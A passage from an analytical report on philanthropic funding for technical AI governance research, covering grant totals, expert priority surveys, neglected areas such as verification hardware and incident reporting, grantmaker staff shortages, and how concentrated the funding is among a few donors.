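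*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also finds that governance funding grew ahead of the number of publications, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted far more attention than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grant records leave out company spending, and AI companies fund a lot of interpretability research themselves. A shortage of governance papers does not show that the money was wasted, since some of the work produces advice, software or standards instead.

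None of these estimates has a separate figure for technical AI governance. The private funding in the table totals between $29 million and $127 million, or about 1% to 5% of the $2.4 billion in Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 combined. The true share of recorded funding is slightly lower, because the table also includes grants from 2024.

Future totals could be much larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new money might reach AI safety over the next decade. It starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that donors could have about $370 billion in assets and spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes. It then adjusts for how much donors can turn into cash, how quickly they give it away and how much they choose to spend on AI safety. A small change at each step greatly alters the result, so the model is more useful for planning than as evidence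 of what the field will receive.

### One alignment grant against a whole field

Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment organisation, is more than the high estimate for all of technical AI governance and about four times the low estimate. It is also 39 times the size of SFF's hardware round. Coefficient Giving committed more than $320 million in August 2026 alone, so by then its lack of money cannot have been the main reason that technical AI governance received so little.

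The comparison is less fair to earlier years because the hardware calls took place in 2024 and 2025, before this expansion. Most of Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. All its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding totalled only slightly more than it later gave Resolution.

A smaller total also doesn't prove that a field is neglected, because alignment and technical governance research may have very different costs. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to spend more on computing and to pay salaries that can compete for top talent, so an alignment budget can quickly become very large. A mathematician designing a proof protocol may need less than $100,000 a year. Building and attacking tamper-resistant hardware costs much more, so differences in research costs explain only part of the funding gap.

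Spending also depends on how many people are able to do the work. A funder can give $160 million to alignment when it finds a leader it trusts who has a plan for a large organisation. If governance projects lack founders, as Muehlhauser found, offering more money would not immediately raise spending.

To judge whether technical AI governance is more neglected than alignment, a funder would need to know how much good the next million dollars could do in each field. It could compare the best proposals it rejected in each. Funders seldom publish their rejections, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

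## Which gaps remain, and who says so?

The evidence on what technical AI governance lacks comes from lists of research priorities, grantmakers' accounts and the pattern of published grants. Researchers mostly say that certain subjects are neglected, while the largest funder says there are too few people. Some applicants also struggle to get funding because their project is too small, lasts too long or is in the wrong country.

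### Five lists of priorities

Reuel and colleagues published their catalogue of open problems in 2024, and at least four other lists have followed. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the think tank IAPS. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of a conference in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) revises that document following a second meeting in May 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for AI security, led by researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular.

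| List | Who took part | Method | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 33 authors | Sorted open problems by capacity and target | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 researchers invited | Rated research areas in their own fields | 76 of 105 areas |
| Song and colleagues | Over 100 people from 11 countries | Commented on a draft that combined earlier agendas | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | Over 100 people from 13 countries | Updated the 2025 document | None |
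| Gekker and colleagues | Over 20 experts, including 14 at a workshop | Interviews, then scoring | Top ten by importance and by cost-effectiveness |

O'Brien and colleagues asked for two ratings of each area, from 1 to 5. For importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that another $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Then:

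promise = average importance × average tractability

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of 25. Tests for help with CBRN weapons, tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents and tests of hacking skill came next. Tamper-proofing ranked 48th and hardware monitoring and verification 49th, which looks discouraging for the subjects that SFF and Longview chose.

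These ranks are weak evidence, because very few people rated each area. Seven people rated the importance of hardware verification. Their average was 3.57, and they disagreed widely, with a variance of 1.95:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(1.95 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.06 points

The average among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5, which leans towards "unimportant", to 4.6, which is close to the maximum. The first-place ranking of forecasting new abilities is no more secure, because only three people rated its importance. All three gave it 5, and if one had given it 3, it would have dropped to sixth.

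The survey also provides almost no evidence on audits. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any area with fewer than three ratings, which removed all four areas under accountability, including auditing and automated compliance with regulations. They had recruited mainly people who had written technical papers, and asked them to rate only subjects they knew. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% specialised in computing or machine learning and 7% in policy. Regulators might have ranked the areas in nearly the opposite order.

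Both ranked lists place confidential computing higher for importance than for tractability or cost-effectiveness. It protects data and code while a computer is using them, for example with secure enclaves. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth for importance, with auditing protocols seventh and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth, but none of the three made their top ten for cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders treat this kind of security engineering as a two-to-five-year programme costing more than $10 million, whereas SFF's average recommendation for AI hardware was about $455,000.

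Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security audits and red-teaming, and that its staff helped design the workshop. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, but the second-place ranking of red-teaming standards for cost-effectiveness still warrants caution. The result for confidential computing is less suspect because Irregular's disclosed services don't include confidential computing.

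The Singapore documents do not rank subjects, but Bengio and colleagues identify several needs common to every risk they consider, including secure ways for outsiders to evaluate models, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. They also describe a newer problem, which is that AI companies use their best models internally before anyone outside can examine them, including to develop the next models and check their safety. Even basic measures of how far this automation has gone still need work, and governments have no secure way to track it.

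In some areas, Bengio and colleagues do not think a lack of research is the main obstacle. Engineers already know secure systems for outside audits are possible, but someone has to build them and fit them into companies' work. Labels for AI-generated content mostly need common standards and companies willing to adopt them. A funder that pays only for new papers would address neither problem.

Agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it seems because the lists are not independent. Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards, helped write the 2024 catalogue and both Singapore documents. O'Brien and colleagues also used the catalogue as a source, as did Song and colleagues. However, the 2026 contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Huawei, as well as government institutes. Verification hardware remained on the list after this mixed group commented on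 it, which is encouraging.

### Where did the published grants go?

The table sorts published grants into the catalogue's six capacities as a rough test of these priorities. It counts each grant once, by its main purpose, and uses average or maximum sizes where the exact amount is not public. It leaves out general support and awards whose winners or amounts are unknown.

| Capacity | Problem areas in the catalogue | Main grants since 2024 | Total, $ million |
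|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 9 | Two EU research projects, FAR.AI's EU contract, tests by Daniel Kang and AI Safety Fund grantees | 14.3 |
| Access | 5 | OpenMined's secure enclaves | 11.2 |
| Verification | 8 | Zero-knowledge proofs at Illinois, CIFAR's project on synthetic evidence | 1.1 |
| Security | 10 | SFF's hardware round, Saturn Data | 4.6 |
| Operationalisation | 2 | AI Standards Lab | 0.2 |
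| Ecosystem monitoring | 4 | Epoch AI and similar research on AI trends | 76.0 |

Data on AI trends account for $75.7 million of the last row. Assessment and access received about 80% of the other $31.7 million. Assessment received more than the table shows, because O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. The table includes only one of those grants, to Kang, and counting them all would bring assessment to about $39 million. Some of this money has produced tools now in use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Cybench, a Stanford test of hacking skill that evaluators now run on leading models before release.

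Access appears well funded almost entirely because of one grant, the $10.9 million for OpenMined. That grant may date from late 2023, in which case access has received hardly any publicly disclosed funding since.

Verification has the largest mismatch between problems and funding. Its total is low partly because of how the catalogue divides topics. Reuel and colleagues put tamper-resistant chips and limits on computing under security, but checks on what a chip is doing under verification, and a flexHEG does all of these. Moving all the hardware grants to verification would raise its share of the $31.7 million from about 4% to 18%. Longview's unpublished awards could raise it further, since Longview strongly favours local verification in its forum notice, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*.

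Verification remains neglected, but Open Philanthropy's governance call funded one of the few clear grants for it, worth only $615,000. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* reproduces the funder's description, which attributes the grant to a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI.

Incident reporting is probably the clearest gap. Bengio and colleagues want it for every type of risk, and the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser lists incident tracking among the gaps that attract few promising applications. Yet the only published grant mainly for incident reporting is the British one to Carl Macrae at Nottingham,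 worth at most £200,000. Money alone may not be enough, because companies would have to report their own failures, and most will hesitate unless a law or their competitors force them to.

Muehlhauser's list also includes treaty verification, tools to spot dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use, and software that would let a company develop and run a model entirely within confidential computing. It also includes router software that detects and blocks attempts to steal model weights. Longview had already invited proposals for devices that slow such theft, so a call for proposals does not guarantee that anyone suitable will fill the gap.

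### Why public data miss some of the money

A low total in the table may mean nobody has funded the work or the grants have not been published. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that staff first decide whether to publish a grant. They then draft a description, may show it to the recipient, and sometimes wait for the recipient to make its own announcement. Backlogs cause further delays, and some pages combine several grants. A grant for work on chip security could be missing for any of these reasons.

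More of the funding is hard to classify by research area because it was given as general support. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* reproduces the funder's description of $3 million in grants, but the description covers only GovAI's research on AI governance and its work to help build the field. GovAI, IAPS and Oxford's programme have together received about $23.8 million that can't be assigned to a research area in the table. If a tenth of that went to verification, the total for verification would roughly triple.

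Grant data also leave out work that companies and governments do themselves. No published grant since 2024 is specifically for checking the location of chips, but Nvidia has built its own tool to do it. The AI Security Institute's staff evaluate models and NIST's staff work on standards, so assessment and operationalisation have more support than grant data show. Treaty verification is less likely to have support outside grants, since no company has a customer for it and no government has announced a programme.

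### Too few people to give or use the money

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It made both statements while recruiting, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But it also closed a governance call that Muehlhauser would have preferred to keep open, which is stronger evidence of the shortage.

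Other funders may be even shorter of staff. Manifund estimates both the full-time staff who work on AI safety grants at each funder and how much the funder will give in 2026:

| Funder | Expected giving, $ million | Staff | Per person, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 70 | 14 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | 13 | 27 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 2 | 125 |

A funder with $125 million to give away in a year will find it much easier to make a few large grants to famous organisations than to study a proposal for a new kind of tamper-evident seal. This hurts technical AI governance more than most fields, because its projects are often small and reviewers need to understand both the engineering and the policy.

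Coefficient Giving has shown that some of the delay was avoidable. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. However, Coefficient Giving cannot end its shortage of grantmakers simply by hiring more people. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser explained that the team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers.

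As an easier step, a commenter there suggested that Coefficient Giving could tell SFF why it had not funded particular organisations. Other funders could then distinguish applications that failed because nobody had time to read them, which deserve a second look, from those that failed because of a serious flaw. Funders could share these reasons with the applicant's permission, and it would take a few minutes per application.

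Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting good proposals in favour of its most important bets, so more staff would not close every gap. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, which suggests that good research ideas, at least, are not scarce.

### Small, long and distant projects

A researcher who needs $100,000 to test a new idea has fewer obvious places to apply than one who needs $1 million. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects below $200,000 a year to others, and Britain's Challenge Fund, which made smaller grants, has closed. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but Manifund reports that the fund is in transition and may pay late. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 from about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000.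 A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, plans to run SFF's method of choosing grants four times a year with less work for applicants. None of these funds specialises in technical AI governance, so a small dedicated fund with a few expert reviewers would fill a gap.

Another gap is follow-on funding for successful prototypes. SFF funded a year of work on prototypes, but no later call has offered funding to move the best of them into a data centre. The British systemic safety grants were supposed to lead to larger awards, but these have not appeared. Coefficient Giving renews its own grants, but a team with another funder's prototype has to start again. Private investors could take over if a device had buyers, as location checks might. A device for a treaty that does not exist has no buyers, so its developers will need several more years of grants.

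Tools also need maintenance. Song and colleagues warn that tests must stay secure and up to date, or developers may game them. In an invented example, a team builds a test of dangerous biological skills for $500,000. Writing new secret questions and hiring experts to answer them costs another $150,000 a year. After four years, maintenance has cost $600,000, more than the test itself. Most calls fund new projects lasting one to three years. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal shows that a funder will pay for upkeep once an organisation is well established, but a researcher who has built a single useful test is in a weaker position.

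An applicant's location matters even when a call appears open to all. Coefficient Giving accepted applications from every country for its governance call, but warned that organisations without US charitable status would face extra checks and possibly delays. Muehlhauser lists policy work in important but neglected countries among the gaps. A lack of researchers does not seem to be the problem there, since IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals and chose five. Astralis's $10 million call helps, although the countries it gives as examples are all fairly rich.

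### Do a few funders set the agenda?

Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to provide more than half of AI safety funding in 2026, and counts about 70 of the roughly 110 grantmaking staff as its employees. Coefficient Giving focuses on global catastrophes, so a researcher who wants to audit welfare software must look for funding elsewhere or change the question. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post worried that Coefficient Giving was monopolising talent while its incentives might be unsound, and argued that its early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

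New funders often rely on the same people. Julian Hazell, who announced Open Philanthropy's governance call, also helped draft the Astralis Foundation's. Three of the six advisers Astralis names for its call, Markus Anderljung, Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio, are among the 33 people who wrote the field's catalogue. Anderljung's institute, GovAI, and Trager's programme at Oxford both receive money from Coefficient Giving. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and these people know the field well. The danger is that they will make the same mistakes and nobody outside the group will be able to fund an alternative.

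Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. It wrote in 2025 that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller donor, was already paying for such work.

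Coefficient Giving's main defence is that it funded AI safety when few others would. It has supported the field for about a decade, including early research on enforcement mechanisms in chips. It estimates that philanthropists gave 20 times as much for climate change in 2023 as for AI safety and security in 2024, which supports the claim that most foundations stayed away. The estimate does not show that Coefficient Giving chose the right projects, and the funder could have too much influence now even if it deserves credit for starting early.

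Coefficient Giving also says it welcomes dissent. In its governance call, it told applicants that many strong candidates would disagree significantly with its staff, and it invited research that might show a proposed policy to be unworkable or unwise. But it was inviting disagreement about how to prevent a catastrophe, and projects on other harms remained ineligible. Published grant records do not show how many critics applied or received funding. Coefficient Giving could make its case much stronger by citing grants it made for research that challenged its own views.

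Many experts share the donors' concern about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But the definition of catastrophe was broad and included financial losses of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. People who agree to study AI risks may also worry about them more than their colleagues do. The experts placed false information and the centralisation of power among the most important risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Their answers support the funders' sense of urgency but also suggest that the field should study a wider range of harms.

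More donors would help, though perhaps less than it appears. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 donors and says it can usually offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. If they all follow its advice, the new money will add few independent opinions about which work to fund.

Recipients still benefit from a second source. Many leading organisations want no more than a certain share of their budget, s, to come from one funder. Then:

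most that funder can give = money from everyone else × s ÷ (1 − s)

If the limit is half, the main funder can give another dollar for each dollar from someone else. If the limit is a third, it can give only 50 cents.

Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups have more influence when their donors suit the political setting, so a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European money. The argument is even stronger for a device meant to verify a treaty between the United States and China, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a device that only American donors had funded. A modest contribution from a Chinese or Swiss institution that also had the right to inspect and attack the design could help such a project more than a much larger grant from another American foundation.
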